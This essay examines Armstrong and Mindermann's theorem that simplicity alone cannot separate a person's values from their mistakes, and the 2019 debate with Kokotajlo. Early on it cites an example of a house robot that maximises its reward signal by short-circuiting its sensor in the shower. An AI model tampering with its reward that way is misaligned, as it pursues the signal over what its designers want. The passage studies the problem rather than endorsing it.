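Someone who has to act for another person may want to know how badly things could go if he guesses her reward wrongly. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the total reward it brings and the most that any policy could have brought. If *V*(π, *R*) is the expected total for policy π and *V*\*(*R*) is the highest possible total, then

Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(π, *R*).

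Whatever policy π he follows, there is a reward for which his regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had proved a bound of this kind for machines that may receive false reward signals. It describes a house robot that gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. If any signal could be false, the robot can't tell which reward is false, the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

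The proof in the 2017 draft compares a reward *R* with its opposite, −*R*. Any policy that earns a total of *V*(π, *R*) under *R* earns −*V*(π, *R*) under −*R*. Its two regrets therefore add up to

[*V*\*(*R*) − *V*(π, *R*)] + [*V*\*(−*R*) + *V*(π, *R*)] = *V*\*(*R*) + *V*\*(−*R*).

The policy's own total cancels out, so this sum is the same for every policy, and at least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more. The sum is also the largest regret possible under *R*, because the worst policy for *R* is the best one for −*R*. Choosing the *R* that maximizes the sum gives the bound.

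For example, a man has to choose two meals for a friend, and each can be cake or fruit. If he serves something she values at −1 when she values the alternative at 1, he loses 2 on that meal, so the largest possible regret over both meals is 4. Any fixed menu risks this, since she may prefer the opposite at both meals. If he tosses a coin for each meal, his expected regret is at most 2, half of the maximum.

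By Theorem 1, every reward is compatible with her policy, so knowing how she behaves doesn't improve the bound. But the bound is a worst case over all rewards, including ones that nobody has ever had. He can expect to do better than a coin flip if he assumes that she probably likes the food she usually picks, which is an assumption about her planner.

A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* saw little new in this part, because a planner we know nothing about plays the same role as a false signal we know nothing about. The reviewer advised emphasising the paper's points about simplicity.

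### Cake at home, fruit at work

We can usually escape results of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses. A thousand heads in a row give us reason to expect another only if we assume something about the coin, such as that simple patterns are more likely. The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 looks contrived, so we might hope that it is also complicated and that the simplest split is sensible.

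Suppose a woman eats cake at home and fruit at work. Her friends say she values her health but lapses at home. On this intended split, her reward is 1 for fruit and −1 for cake in both places. Her planner picks the food with the highest reward, except at home, where it picks cake if there is any.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate splits that work for any policy. One pairs an *indifferent planner*, which returns the policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. Under this split, the woman eats cake at home and fruit at work without caring about anything.

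Another split has a *greedy planner*, which picks the act with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for everything else, so she wants cake at home and fruit at work and always gets what she wants. The same construction counts any lapse as a success. A man who forgets his umbrella, for example, would have wanted to go out without it. Following one's own policy seems an unnatural thing to want, and philosophers have since asked whether that rules out this split.

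The last split reverses both parts of the greedy split. For any planner *p*, the reversed planner −*p* responds to each reward *R* as *p* would respond to −*R*, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The reversed greedy planner picks the act with the lowest reward, and the reward for following the policy is −1. On this split, the woman hates cake at home and fruit at work, and she always does what she hates. We can reverse the intended split in the same way.

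| Split | Reward at home (cake, fruit) | Reward at work (cake, fruit) | What the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | Cake at home, highest reward at work |
| Intended, reversed | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Cake at home, lowest reward at work |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Cake at home, fruit at work |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward |
| Greedy, reversed | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward |

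All five splits give the same behaviour, but they would lead a helpful friend to do very different things. On the intended split, he should keep cake out of her house. On the greedy split, he should make sure she always has cake at home. On the reversed intended split, he should bring cake to her office as well.

### Building a degenerate split from any other

If we have a program for any split of a policy into planner and reward, we can turn it into a degenerate split with a little extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations that any sensible programming language should be able to express briefly.

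| Operation | What it does | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | Adds a reward of zero to a planner | 10 |
| *f*₂ | Adds the greedy planner to a reward | 50 |
| *f*₃ | Runs a planner on its reward to get the policy | 30 |
| *f*₄ | Reverses both the planner and the reward | 20 |
| *f*₅ | Turns a policy into a planner that ignores its reward | 20 |
| *f*₆ | Turns a policy into a reward of 1 for following it, 0 otherwise | 40 |

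The greedy planner needs only a loop that tries each act and keeps the best one so far. Suppose that the shortest program for any split of a real person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits. To build the indifferent split from it, we run the planner on its reward (30 extra bits), wrap the resulting policy in a planner that ignores its input (20) and add a reward of zero (10), for a total of 1,000,060 bits. To build the greedy split, we run the planner on its reward (30), write a reward for following the resulting policy (40) and add the greedy planner (50), for a total of 1,000,120. Reversing the result takes another 20 bits, so the reversed greedy split needs at most 1,000,140.

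A programming language is *c-reasonable* if these three constructions, and a reversal by itself, each lengthen the shortest program for a split by at most *c* bits. In the example, *c* is 140. By Proposition 7, each of the three degenerate splits is within *c* bits of the shortest split of the policy in a *c*-reasonable language.

To prove this, let *m* be the length of the shortest split. Each construction begins by running the planner on its reward, which gives the policy, so it produces the same degenerate split whichever split of the policy we start with. If we start with the shortest, the degenerate split takes at most *m* + *c* bits. It takes at least *m* bits because it is also a split of the policy.

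The proposition matters for a complete human policy, where an extra 140 bits are a tiny fraction of the total. It isn't useful for the woman with the cake, because her whole policy can be written in 2 bits.

Even so, Proposition 7 only places the degenerate splits within 140 bits of the minimum, which doesn't show that simplicity favours them over the intended split. The standard way to treat simplicity as evidence is to halve a split's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the intended split were the shortest, at 1,000,000 bits, a degenerate split of 1,000,140 bits would be about 10⁴² times less probable.

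Proposition 8 is that, in a *c*-reasonable language, the lengths of any split (*p*, *R*) and its reverse (−*p*, −*R*) differ by at most *c* bits. Suppose the shortest program for the intended split takes 1,050,000 bits, and reversing a split adds 20. The reverse then takes at most 1,050,020 bits. It can't be much shorter than the intended split either. If it took only 1,049,000 bits, we could reverse it again and get the intended split in 1,049,020, which is less than the 1,050,000 we assumed was the shortest possible.

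So even if we had another reason to discard the three degenerate splits, simplicity would hardly help us decide whether someone loves or hates the things she loves under the intended split. If reversing a split added 20 bits, the odds would favor the shorter split by about a million to one, but we would need to know which split is shorter. In the cake example neither split is longer, since we can write "lowest" instead of "highest" and change the signs of the rewards without adding any code.

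### Which programming language?

We could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the intended split and every other split takes millions of bits to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such a language because its basic operations would be extremely long. They call a language *reasonable* if it is *c*-reasonable for some *c* that we intuitively find low enough, so what counts as reasonable is partly a matter of judgement.

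Some languages that favour the intended split meet this requirement. We can take an ordinary language and add one short symbol for that split. The basic operations stay as short as before, so both propositions still hold. The intended split now takes perhaps 1 bit, and we can build the indifferent split from it in about 61 bits. The intended split is then the simplest, although the degenerate splits are still close to the minimum.

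Defenders of description length usually argue that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) explains that we can run a program from one language in another by putting a translator in front of it, so switching languages changes lengths by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. But the constant can be as large as we like. A translator for the language with the special symbol would have to spell out the whole intended split.

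The constant matters less when we use simplicity to make predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a result that when we use a standard simplicity-based method to predict a computable deterministic sequence, the number of mistakes is at most the length of the shortest program for that sequence. A bad choice of language can add only a limited number of mistakes. But two splits of one policy always make the same predictions, so we can't use prediction mistakes to correct for a language that favours the wrong split.

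Nobody has found a natural choice of programming language that would settle the matter. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, started from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate. He modelled computers imitating one another at random and looked for stable long-run probabilities to rank them by, but proved that none exist. Another proposal is to accept only languages with a short translator in some reference language, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, we would then have to choose the reference language.

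*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a little more hope, arguing that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how to encode programs, and that a natural encoding is easier to recognise than a natural machine. Lewis faced the same problem with definitions and looked to physics for a vocabulary, but physics gives no obvious guidance on how to write programs for planners and rewards.

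### Why the intended split may be longer

Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that the intended split is not among the shortest, but the propositions don't imply this. A proof would need a precise definition of the intended split, and finding one would largely solve the original problem.

The 2017 draft had presented a similar claim as a theorem. It considered how far each act falls short of the best available act, judged by the person's own reward:

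*B*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, π(*s*)) − max over *a* of *R*(*s*, *a*).

Here *s* is a situation and *a* is an act. On the intended split, the woman with the cake has a *B* of −1 − 1 = −2 at home and 1 − 1 = 0 at work. On the indifferent and greedy splits, *B* is 0 everywhere, and on the reversed greedy split it is −1 everywhere. For a real person, the intended split would give a long list of shortfalls of many sizes. Some of them wouldn't be mistakes, since a sensible person often gives up an immediate reward for a later one.

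A program for the intended split needs only a little extra code to compute both the policy and this list. If the policy and the list together take 50,000 bits more than the policy alone, the intended split must also take nearly 50,000 bits more than the policy. The degenerate splits take hardly more bits than the policy, so they are simpler than the intended split.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that no short program can work out the list from the policy, which is most of what it needs to establish. The reviewer who had found little new in the bound on regret called this a strong assumption that the paper didn't justify, and also thought the authors had chosen the size of the gap to make the proof work. The authors' reply about the assumption seemed convincing to the reviewer, who still expected the claim to be true. The published version calls it a conjecture and gives three informal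 arguments for it, though critics have disputed it since 2019.

One argument is that human irrationality is more complicated than it feels to us. *Normative assumptions*, a blog post by Armstrong, illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing an irrelevant high number. Almost everyone regards this as a bias. But suppose people also offer more if the seller compliments them than if he insults them. Armstrong finds this partly reasonable, and perfectly reasonable if the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world. The intended split therefore has to specify which influences are mistakes and in what circumstances, instead of using a simple rule that people should ignore whatever happened just before a sale.

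This doesn't yet make the intended split longer than the degenerate ones. The policy is complicated too, because it also includes how people respond to random numbers, compliments and insults, and every split has to contain it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue the intended split depends on many choices that the policy doesn't settle. We can know that a woman pays more after a compliment without knowing whether that is a mistake. Armstrong thinks different people and cultures would resolve such questions very differently.

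How much this adds depends on whether the choices have anything in common. If the intended split requires 10,000 independent yes-or-no judgements about what counts as a mistake, it needs about 10,000 bits on top of the policy, far more than the 140 in the example. If a short rule settles nearly all of them, it might need only a few hundred. We can't tell which is true from people's disagreement about such cases, because two people could each follow a fairly simple rule and still disagree.

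The remaining argument is that people have looked for a simple way to infer values and mistakes from behaviour and haven't found one. This is some evidence that none exists, but a short program can be very hard to find. There is no general method for calculating the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, so we can only keep searching and record the shortest one found so far.

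### Other measures of simplicity

Description length does not measure how long a program takes to run, and the greedy split can be very slow. To pick a meal from 100 foods, the greedy planner has to compute the reward of each one. Each computation runs the whole policy to check whether it prescribes that food, so the policy runs 100 times to produce a single choice.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalise running time. *Kt* adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs for the planner and the reward, and *KT* adds the running time itself. Both measures use whichever programs give the lowest total.

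Neither measure penalizes the indifferent split, because its planner runs the policy once and doesn't use the reward. Even the slow version of the greedy split gets only a small penalty under *Kt*, because running the policy 100 times instead of once adds about log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The penalty under *KT* could be very large.

They avoid the penalty by letting the planner read the source code of the reward. The planner checks whether the code has the form "run this policy, and give 1 if the act matches and 0 otherwise". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and returns the result. Otherwise, it compares the rewards of all the acts. This planner always makes the same choice as the ordinary greedy planner, so it is the same planner with a faster program. According to their Proposition 10, whose proof they only sketch, the degenerate splits then stay close to the minimum under both measures.

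Limiting the complexity of the reward alone would still allow the indifferent split, whose reward is zero. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone would still allow the greedy split and its reverse, whose planners are about as simple as planners can be.

Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate splits, because each has one trivial component. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we can combine the splits. When the woman is at home, we can use the indifferent planner with zero reward, and when she is at work, the greedy planner with a reward for following her policy. For a real person, we would look for a simple way to divide all her situations into two groups, so that about half of her policy goes into the planner and half into the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the intended split to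 be simpler than such a mixture. They also complain that most people who propose this kind of requirement just want to avoid the result and have no principled view of planners and rewards. It would be odd if a person's values had to be exactly as complex as her way of pursuing them.

A comment on Armstrong's post *reward learning summary* offers a better reason for preferring some planners to others. Evolution might favour planners that do well at pursuing many different goals, so we could score each planner by the average reward it would earn if we chose its goal at random. The indifferent planner would score badly because it does the same thing whatever the goal, and the reversed greedy planner would score worse. But a planner that never made mistakes would score best, and with a suitable reward it could explain everything a person does as exactly what she wanted.

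Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that similar tricks would defeat many other measures. Rohin Shah, who introduced a later repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, found the proof suggestive but noted that it is specific to description length and doesn't clearly extend to other ways of favouring simple hypotheses.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore use normative assumptions to choose between splits. In the 2017 draft, they imagine someone at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. We would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. But on the greedy split, he wanted to get it wrong and then to swear and blush. To reject that interpretation, we have to assume that embarrassment is evidence of what a person values.

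A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* objected that a single everyday act is enough to exclude the most absurd rewards. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich. A split that reverses a sensible person's reward implies that the reader would rather have been stabbed in the stomach, which the reader thought we could safely reject. Armstrong agreed that particular rewards are easy to exclude, but thought that too many simple ones would remain. Adding examples until only the intended reward was left would in effect mean writing that reward out by hand. The reader thought that a few simple constraints might work well enough, while Armstrong expected them to become much trickier once someone tried to state them precisely. Neither tested this. The reader's judgement about the knife is itself a normative assumption, although hardly anyone would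 dispute it.

Looking inside a person's head might seem to make such assumptions unnecessary. Another appendix describes a poker game in which Alice calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and take his confident play as a sign that he has the better hand. In this situation, the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see that she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. If we saw that she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, we would conclude that she wants to seduce him.

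This works only if we know which part of Alice's brain represents her chance of winning. A variable in a computer program might have a helpful name, but the name could be misleading, and brains don't have such labels. So even if we find the right mechanism, we still have to work out what it represents, which is Lewis's problem of assigning contents to a person's inner states.

Armstrong's post on regret, *Normative assumptions*, shows how an assumption and a preference for simplicity can be used together. A person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. We cannot infer from this alone which one she wants, since she might just enjoy saying those words. If we assume that expressions of regret reveal what people value, we can conclude that she prefers the sword.

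She might still be anti-rational, always doing the opposite of what would serve her goals. She would then want the sword and want to lie about it, but fail completely at lying. To test this, we could give her ways to improve her chances of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and is then pleased to have it, the simplest explanation is that she is rational. To avoid that conclusion, we would need a more complicated planner that is rational about getting swords and anti-rational about expressing preferences. If she behaves the same way in many variations of the experiment, simplicity more strongly favors the explanation that she is rational.

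But people don't always mean what they say about a gift, especially to the relative who gave it. A realistic version of the assumption has to specify when expressions of regret are sincere, which brings back much of the complexity we hoped to avoid. Armstrong holds that such assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward, so we can't check them against a further fact about what she really values. We can only ask whether the resulting definition seems good. This is close to Lewis's view that the constraints on interpretation are part of what makes an attribution correct, except that Lewis thought common sense had already settled those constraints.

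*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats the problem as unsolved for methods that use only behaviour. It describes some researchers who model people's mistakes by studying how they act in tasks where the reward is already known. For example, we can learn how skilled a driver is if we assume that she doesn't want to hit obstacles. That assumption is also normative, and to apply what we learn to other tasks, we have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes there.

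Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that current methods can work well on well-specified problems, but no method, however powerful, will find a person's values from her policy and a preference for simplicity alone. They also point out that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree in these judgements. People can't reach such judgements by observation alone, so they must already share some normative assumptions. Anyone who wants to infer values from behaviour will have to identify those assumptions and build them into their method.

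## From 2019: Whether the intended split could still be the simplest

Armstrong and Mindermann didn't prove Conjecture 9, so the intended split might still be slightly shorter than every degenerate one, which would be enough for simplicity to favor it. In 2019, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in an online post that their paper gave no good reason to reject this possibility. Armstrong and several other readers replied in the comments.

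### What a degenerate split has inside it

We build each degenerate split from the policy, so its program must include a way to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest way is to write down the intended planner and reward and run the planner on the reward. If the intended split takes 1,000,000 bits, the indifferent split takes 1,000,060, using the lengths assumed earlier. Someone who tried every program from shortest to longest would reach the intended split first. If each extra bit halves a split's probability, the intended split is about 10¹⁸ times as probable as the indifferent one.

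The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, as Kokotajlo calls it, is that the intended split is the simplest way to generate the policy. It is compatible with Proposition 7, under which the degenerate splits need only be close to the minimum complexity. Kokotajlo suspects that the hypothesis is false but thinks the paper's three arguments against it fail.

One argument against the intended split being the simplest is that human irrationality is very complicated. Kokotajlo agrees that it is, but replies that a person's policy comes from a huge, messy network of neurons in a varied world, so every way of producing it will be long. The length of the intended split therefore matters only relative to the alternatives.

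Another argument is that the intended split contains information that the policy lacks. Kokotajlo replies that the same is true of every other way of generating the policy, because there are many ways and choosing one adds information. As an analogy, he notes that "20 digits of 9s" is shorter than the row of nines it describes, even though it also contains the spelling of "digits".

The last argument is that people have looked for a simple way to separate values from mistakes and haven't found one. But physicists haven't found all the true laws either. They also rely on hunches and rules of thumb, since nobody can go through all possible theories in order of length. Many of us still think that simplicity would in principle lead them to the true laws, given enough data and computing power.

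### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo takes the comparison with physics further. Physicists explain the history of the universe by its initial conditions and the laws that turn them into everything that follows. We can also split the same history in silly ways. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a law that the actual history then happens, or they could be the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Either split takes hardly more bits to specify than the shortest description of the history.

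The arguments for Conjecture 9 then seem to apply to physics too. The true laws are complicated, and they contain information that a list of events doesn't, such as what would follow from an interaction that never occurs. Yet few philosophers of science would accept this as proof that simplicity can't help us find the laws of nature. So Kokotajlo thinks the arguments prove too much.

Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run. Their task corresponds to finding a person's policy, and dividing that policy into planner and reward is a further step. Perfectly rational physicists with infinite data could finish their task, but even after learning everything about someone's policy, we would still have to decide how to divide it.

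But physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. Kokotajlo asks whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if we had posted the launch codes on the internet. On the theory with the void, the law produces the actual history whatever the initial conditions are, so posting the codes would have changed nothing. Even someone who knew every event in history would need a better division between law and initial conditions to answer such questions.

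One commenter accepted the parallel and doubted that the shortest description of history would answer such questions. If it did, the commenter thought, it would be because the world really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever its state. The commenter would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour.

Another commenter gave what seems to be the best reason for treating the two cases differently. Laws turn each state of the world into the next, so a single history shows the same laws at work on a vast number of inputs. Even a 25-frame film of a falling ball shows 24 steps, and one rule has to cover them all. With a person, we see only one policy and never see the reward that went into it. To work out her planner in the same way, we would have to see which policies it produced from other rewards.

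The stakes differ too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which shares an author with the impossibility paper, describes a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories give the same predictions, so no evidence will ever favour one over the other, and the choice would matter only to someone who cared about angels.

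The choice between two splits of a policy matters to anyone who wants to help the person who follows it. If a woman drinks coffee every morning, a friend might infer that she would rather not but can't wake up without it, and so help her cut down. A reader of the post pointed out that this kind of reasoning can also justify something terrible. The friend might decide that the woman's mistake is never having tried heroin, since she would act as if she wanted it once she did.

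### Mistakes and compressed files

Armstrong's main defence of the conjecture was close to the argument of the 2017 draft. The intended split yields both the person's policy and a complicated list of their mistakes, so its program must be at least about as long as the shortest program for both.

Kokotajlo objected that if extra information made a split longer, every way of generating the policy would be longer than the policy's shortest program, which is impossible. Armstrong replied that he was comparing programs with different outputs, since one kind produces a policy and the other produces a planner and a reward, from which we can work out the policy and the mistakes. This also answers the point about the row of nines, because the spelling of "digits" isn't part of what that description produces.

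He explained the difference with two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture and a second, complex one. If both files are as small as possible and the second picture is at least slightly independent of the first, the file with both pictures has to be larger.

Kokotajlo said that this begged the question. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended planner and reward, so the list of mistakes adds almost nothing to its length. Similarly, the smallest file for a long animated film might store models of the characters and rooms, together with the camera's positions. Adding a second film of the same scenes from another angle would require only new camera positions, even though every frame would look different. Armstrong's argument requires a person's mistakes to be more like a film of something else, which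 would need new models too.

He accepted that there might be a simple way to work out the mistakes from the policy, but he thought that anyone who claimed this should support it, and that the failure to find such a method was evidence against it. He also gave a rule for how much information the method would need. Suppose that *n* programs generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that generates both the policy and the mistakes. Given the policy, we need about log₂ *n* more bits to pick out that shortest program. For 1,000 such programs, this is about 10 bits.

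The failure to find a method is weaker evidence than Armstrong suggests, because if Kokotajlo is right, we already know one. We take the policy and the number 1,000,000, which we can write in 20 bits, then run every program that is 1,000,000 bits long side by side until one outputs a planner and a reward that yield the policy. This gives us the intended split, unless another split has the same length. The instructions are short, but following them means running 2^1,000,000 programs, which nobody will ever do. So people would have failed to find the intended split whether or not it was the shortest.

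Armstrong is right that the intended split can't be much shorter than a program for both the policy and the mistakes. He hasn't shown that such a program is much longer than one for the policy alone. Kokotajlo has shown that the two programs might be almost the same length, but he gives no evidence that they are.

Armstrong also suspected that the intended split seems simpler to us than it is. We can't switch off our habit of reading other people's minds, which makes it easy to say what someone wants and where she went wrong. Writing the habit down as code would be very hard. Kokotajlo agreed, but repeated that the policy might be just as hard to write down.

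They also disagreed about rivals other than the three standard degenerate splits. Armstrong wasn't very worried about those three, since two bits of information would exclude them. But he argued that other splits that are almost as bad would fit the new information, and that excluding them all would again amount to writing out the intended split by hand. Kokotajlo replied that if his hypothesis is true, these rivals don't matter, because they are all longer than the intended split.

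The commenter who had doubted that people have a reward in their heads thought it would take a lot of luck for the intended split to be the simplest. If *N* splits have about the same length, the chance that the intended one is the shortest is about 1/*N*. Kokotajlo answered that similar lengths aren't equal lengths. Adding a pointless twist to any theory will usually make it longer, because the result contains both the original theory and the twist. This answer covers only splits made by modifying the intended one, not any that are short for some other reason.

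### The reversed split again

Kokotajlo's answer works less well for the split that reverses both the planner and the reward, which is almost the same length as the original. Kokotajlo thought that if simplicity couldn't choose between these two, it would be useless everywhere, because any theory has a bizarre variant in which two changes cancel out. Armstrong replied that simplicity does work elsewhere, so values must be a special case.

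Physics does have pairs of descriptions like this. If we called the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative, and switched every other charge to match, all our predictions would stay the same. Nobody needs simplicity to choose between these descriptions, because they differ only in their labels. But loving cake and hating it differ in more than labels, and someone choosing a friend's birthday present needs to know which is true of him.

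Kokotajlo is right that most twins are longer than the original. But the reversed split need not be longer, so we can't use length to tell which split is the original. To choose between them, we have to assume something like "people usually do what serves their values". This is a normative assumption, although it adds only one bit and almost everyone would accept it. Without it, a preference for simplicity might leave us with two splits that differ on everything the person cares about.

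### Whether the split is a fact about the world

Armstrong doesn't think the division into planner and reward is a natural fact about people. He says we choose to treat people this way, much as the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we treat things as having beliefs and desires because it helps us predict what they will do. Armstrong's purpose, though, is to find out what people prefer so that we can satisfy those preferences. Kokotajlo was unsure but inclined to agree, and thought the question didn't matter for their argument.

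The meaning of his hypothesis depends on whether people's brains contain something like a planner and a reward. If they do, the shortest program for their behaviour may be short because it works in the same way as the brain, and simplicity could then be evidence of what they want. If they don't, the shortest split might still be the one that human judges would accept, but we would need another explanation of why the two coincide.

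In an online talk, Armstrong argued that even knowing how someone's mind works might not be enough. He described an agent whose observations affect its knowledge, whose knowledge can change its preferences, and whose knowledge and preferences combine to produce an action. If we saw a diagram of this agent without the labels, we could swap "knowledge" and "preferences", because they have the same form. We would also have to decide where the agent ends, since drivers sometimes say they can feel the wheels of the car.

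Another researcher, Daniel Filan, objected that our notion of preference is richer than this. For example, people are more inclined to choose what they prefer, which would rule out the reversed split, on which they choose what they least prefer. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer notion, but said that each such assumption removes a huge number of possibilities and still leaves too many. He hoped that once we had made the hardest 2 per cent or so of the assumptions, psychologists' findings about bias could supply the rest.

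In the same talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to treat people as fully rational, and *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same claim. The proofs show only that such explanations are nearly the simplest, and Kokotajlo's objection applies to the difference between the two claims.

### What people say they want

One reader thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem. The reader wanted a split to fit all our evidence, including what people say about their own values, as when a woman says that if she were more rational, she would be exercising instead of watching television. The reader thought that a degenerate split might be the simplest explanation of a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but that we know much more about people. We would also know more about aliens from our own universe, because we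 could consider how they had evolved and what they seemed to say about their values. But we have no evidence from nature about how to separate its laws from its initial conditions. Kokotajlo agreed that this was an important difference.

Armstrong answered that we still have to interpret what people say, and that we need some way to tell whether their claims about their own values are true. In the formal model, a person's statements are already part of her policy, so every split fits them. On the greedy split, the woman wanted to watch television and also wanted to say that she ought to be exercising. Her words are evidence against this split only if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

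The intended reward might still take fewer bits to specify than Armstrong's argument suggests, because the woman's complete policy includes how she would answer any question about her values. We could write a program that queries the policy about how good each act would be and uses the answers as the reward. We could then pair this reward with the indifferent planner, which returns her policy whatever the reward. Suppose the question and the scoring instructions take 500 bits, and the rest of the construction takes 50. If the shortest split takes 1,000,000 bits, this split takes at most 1,000,550.

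If the woman's answers are accurate, a split that gives her real values takes only a few hundred bits more than her policy alone. We don't have to add thousands of separate judgements about what counts as a mistake, because she would make those judgements herself if we asked. But the indifferent split with a reward of zero takes at most 1,000,060 bits. If the new split really needed all 1,000,550, it would be less probable by a factor of more than 10¹⁴⁷, even though it adds so few bits to her policy.

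If we ask people, we also have to decide which answers to use. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* cites experiments in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it would be rational to do in a well-known puzzle about choice. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. People's reports of their own values can also depend on the order of the questions. We would therefore have to choose how and when to ask, and we can't tell from a person's policy which way of asking reveals their real values.

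Another suggestion is to teach aliens by example, showing them some people who want to take a walk and others who want to braid their hair, with each desire correctly labelled. After enough examples, the aliens might form a general concept of wanting, although they would still be unsure about borderline cases. This seems plausible, but the labels would contain our own judgements about what people want. In his talk, Armstrong likewise concluded that a machine can't learn an agent's preferences without some supervision.

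### The man who gives to charity

Kokotajlo tried out his hypothesis on a man who seems to care about the poor. The man gives little, he gives where people can see him, and his gifts do little good. We could say that he wants the poor to be better off, but then we need a special explanation for each of these habits. We don't need any if we say instead that he wants his friends to believe that he cares, and wants to believe it himself. This attribution can even account for an anonymous gift, since he would know about it.

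With the special explanations included, both attributions fit his behaviour equally well, but the second is much simpler. If we infer from this that he doesn't really care about the poor, we are using simplicity to find out what he wants. If we think he does care, even though that attribution is more complicated, we need more than simplicity to find out what he wants. Kokotajlo didn't think the case counted against his hypothesis, but said someone might persuade him otherwise.

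The second attribution has the more complicated reward, since we can't describe wanting people to think that you care about the poor without mentioning such care. It gains simplicity only by not having to explain his habits separately, so whether it is simpler overall depends on whether we would need those explanations anyway.

Suppose he also forgets to renew his passport, buys insurance without reading the policy, and tells everyone about his marathons. A program for his whole life would already have to include his carelessness and his love of attention. These traits could also explain his giving without making the program longer. This could reverse the result, as some invented lengths show.

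| Bits needed | He cares about the poor | He wants to seem to care |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 200 | 250 |
| Special explanations of his giving | 300 | 0 |
| Total for his giving alone | 500 | 250 |
| Total if his other habits explain his giving | 200 | 250 |

So we shouldn't judge the man by his donations alone, even if we trust simplicity. Most people who know him would probably agree, because they would want to know whether he is careless about everything or only about the poor.

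But we can't learn much about the degenerate splits from this example. On the greedy split, the man wants to give exactly as much as he does, in exactly the way he does. The program for this split is slightly longer than the one for his policy, whichever of the two ordinary attributions is simpler. So even if simplicity is a good way to choose between the explanations people normally consider, a degenerate split could still be simpler than both.

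### Shorter routes to the policy

Kokotajlo's main doubt about his hypothesis is whether the shortest program for a policy would have anything to do with the person's mind. He imagines another universe with fairly simple laws, where intelligent beings evolve and run enormous simulations, including one of our universe. They write down Kokotajlo's policy in giant flaming letters. A program could then produce his policy by simulating their universe until it finds the letters and reading them out.

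This program could be much shorter than any description of his values and habits. Suppose the laws of the other universe take 5,000 bits and the instructions for finding the letters take 1,000. The policy then takes 6,000 bits to specify instead of about 1,000,000, and the degenerate splits take only slightly more. The shortest program for the policy would no longer go through the intended planner and reward, so Kokotajlo's hypothesis would be false.

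A program like this would take an extremely long time to run, so Kokotajlo thinks that, for a finite mind, we should use a measure that also penalises slow programs. The penalty has to be large enough to exclude the flaming letters. If the simulation takes 10¹²⁰ steps, adding the logarithm of the running time contributes only about 400 bits, and the flaming letters are still easily the simplest option. Adding the running time itself excludes them.

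Armstrong replied that the degenerate splits stay close to the minimum on measures of this kind too. Kokotajlo agreed, but said that the intended split could still be the simplest once we count speed. The argument about length then repeats with a different measure. The commenter who had put the intended split's chances at 1/*N* thought the new measure was little better than the old one.

Kokotajlo also doubts the concepts of planner and reward themselves. He expects a better science of the mind to explain behaviour with new concepts, and the simplest program for a person's behaviour to have many parts. People will then disagree about which parts to respect as her values and which to improve on as her way of pursuing them. He thinks these disagreements may be impossible to resolve, and that we will need a philosophical debate about what rationality is.

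The same difficulty can arise even when the shortest program has just two parts. Consider a beginner at chess who always takes the most valuable piece she can and never thinks about her opponent's reply. The shortest program for her moves might have a reward that counts the pieces she takes and a planner that looks one move ahead. We would say that she wants to win but overestimates the value of taking pieces. To include this in the program, we would have to add a definition of checkmate and a planner that replaces the goal of winning with the goal of taking pieces. The program would then be longer but produce the same moves.

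## 2018 to 2026: Scoring a goal by how much behaviour it explains

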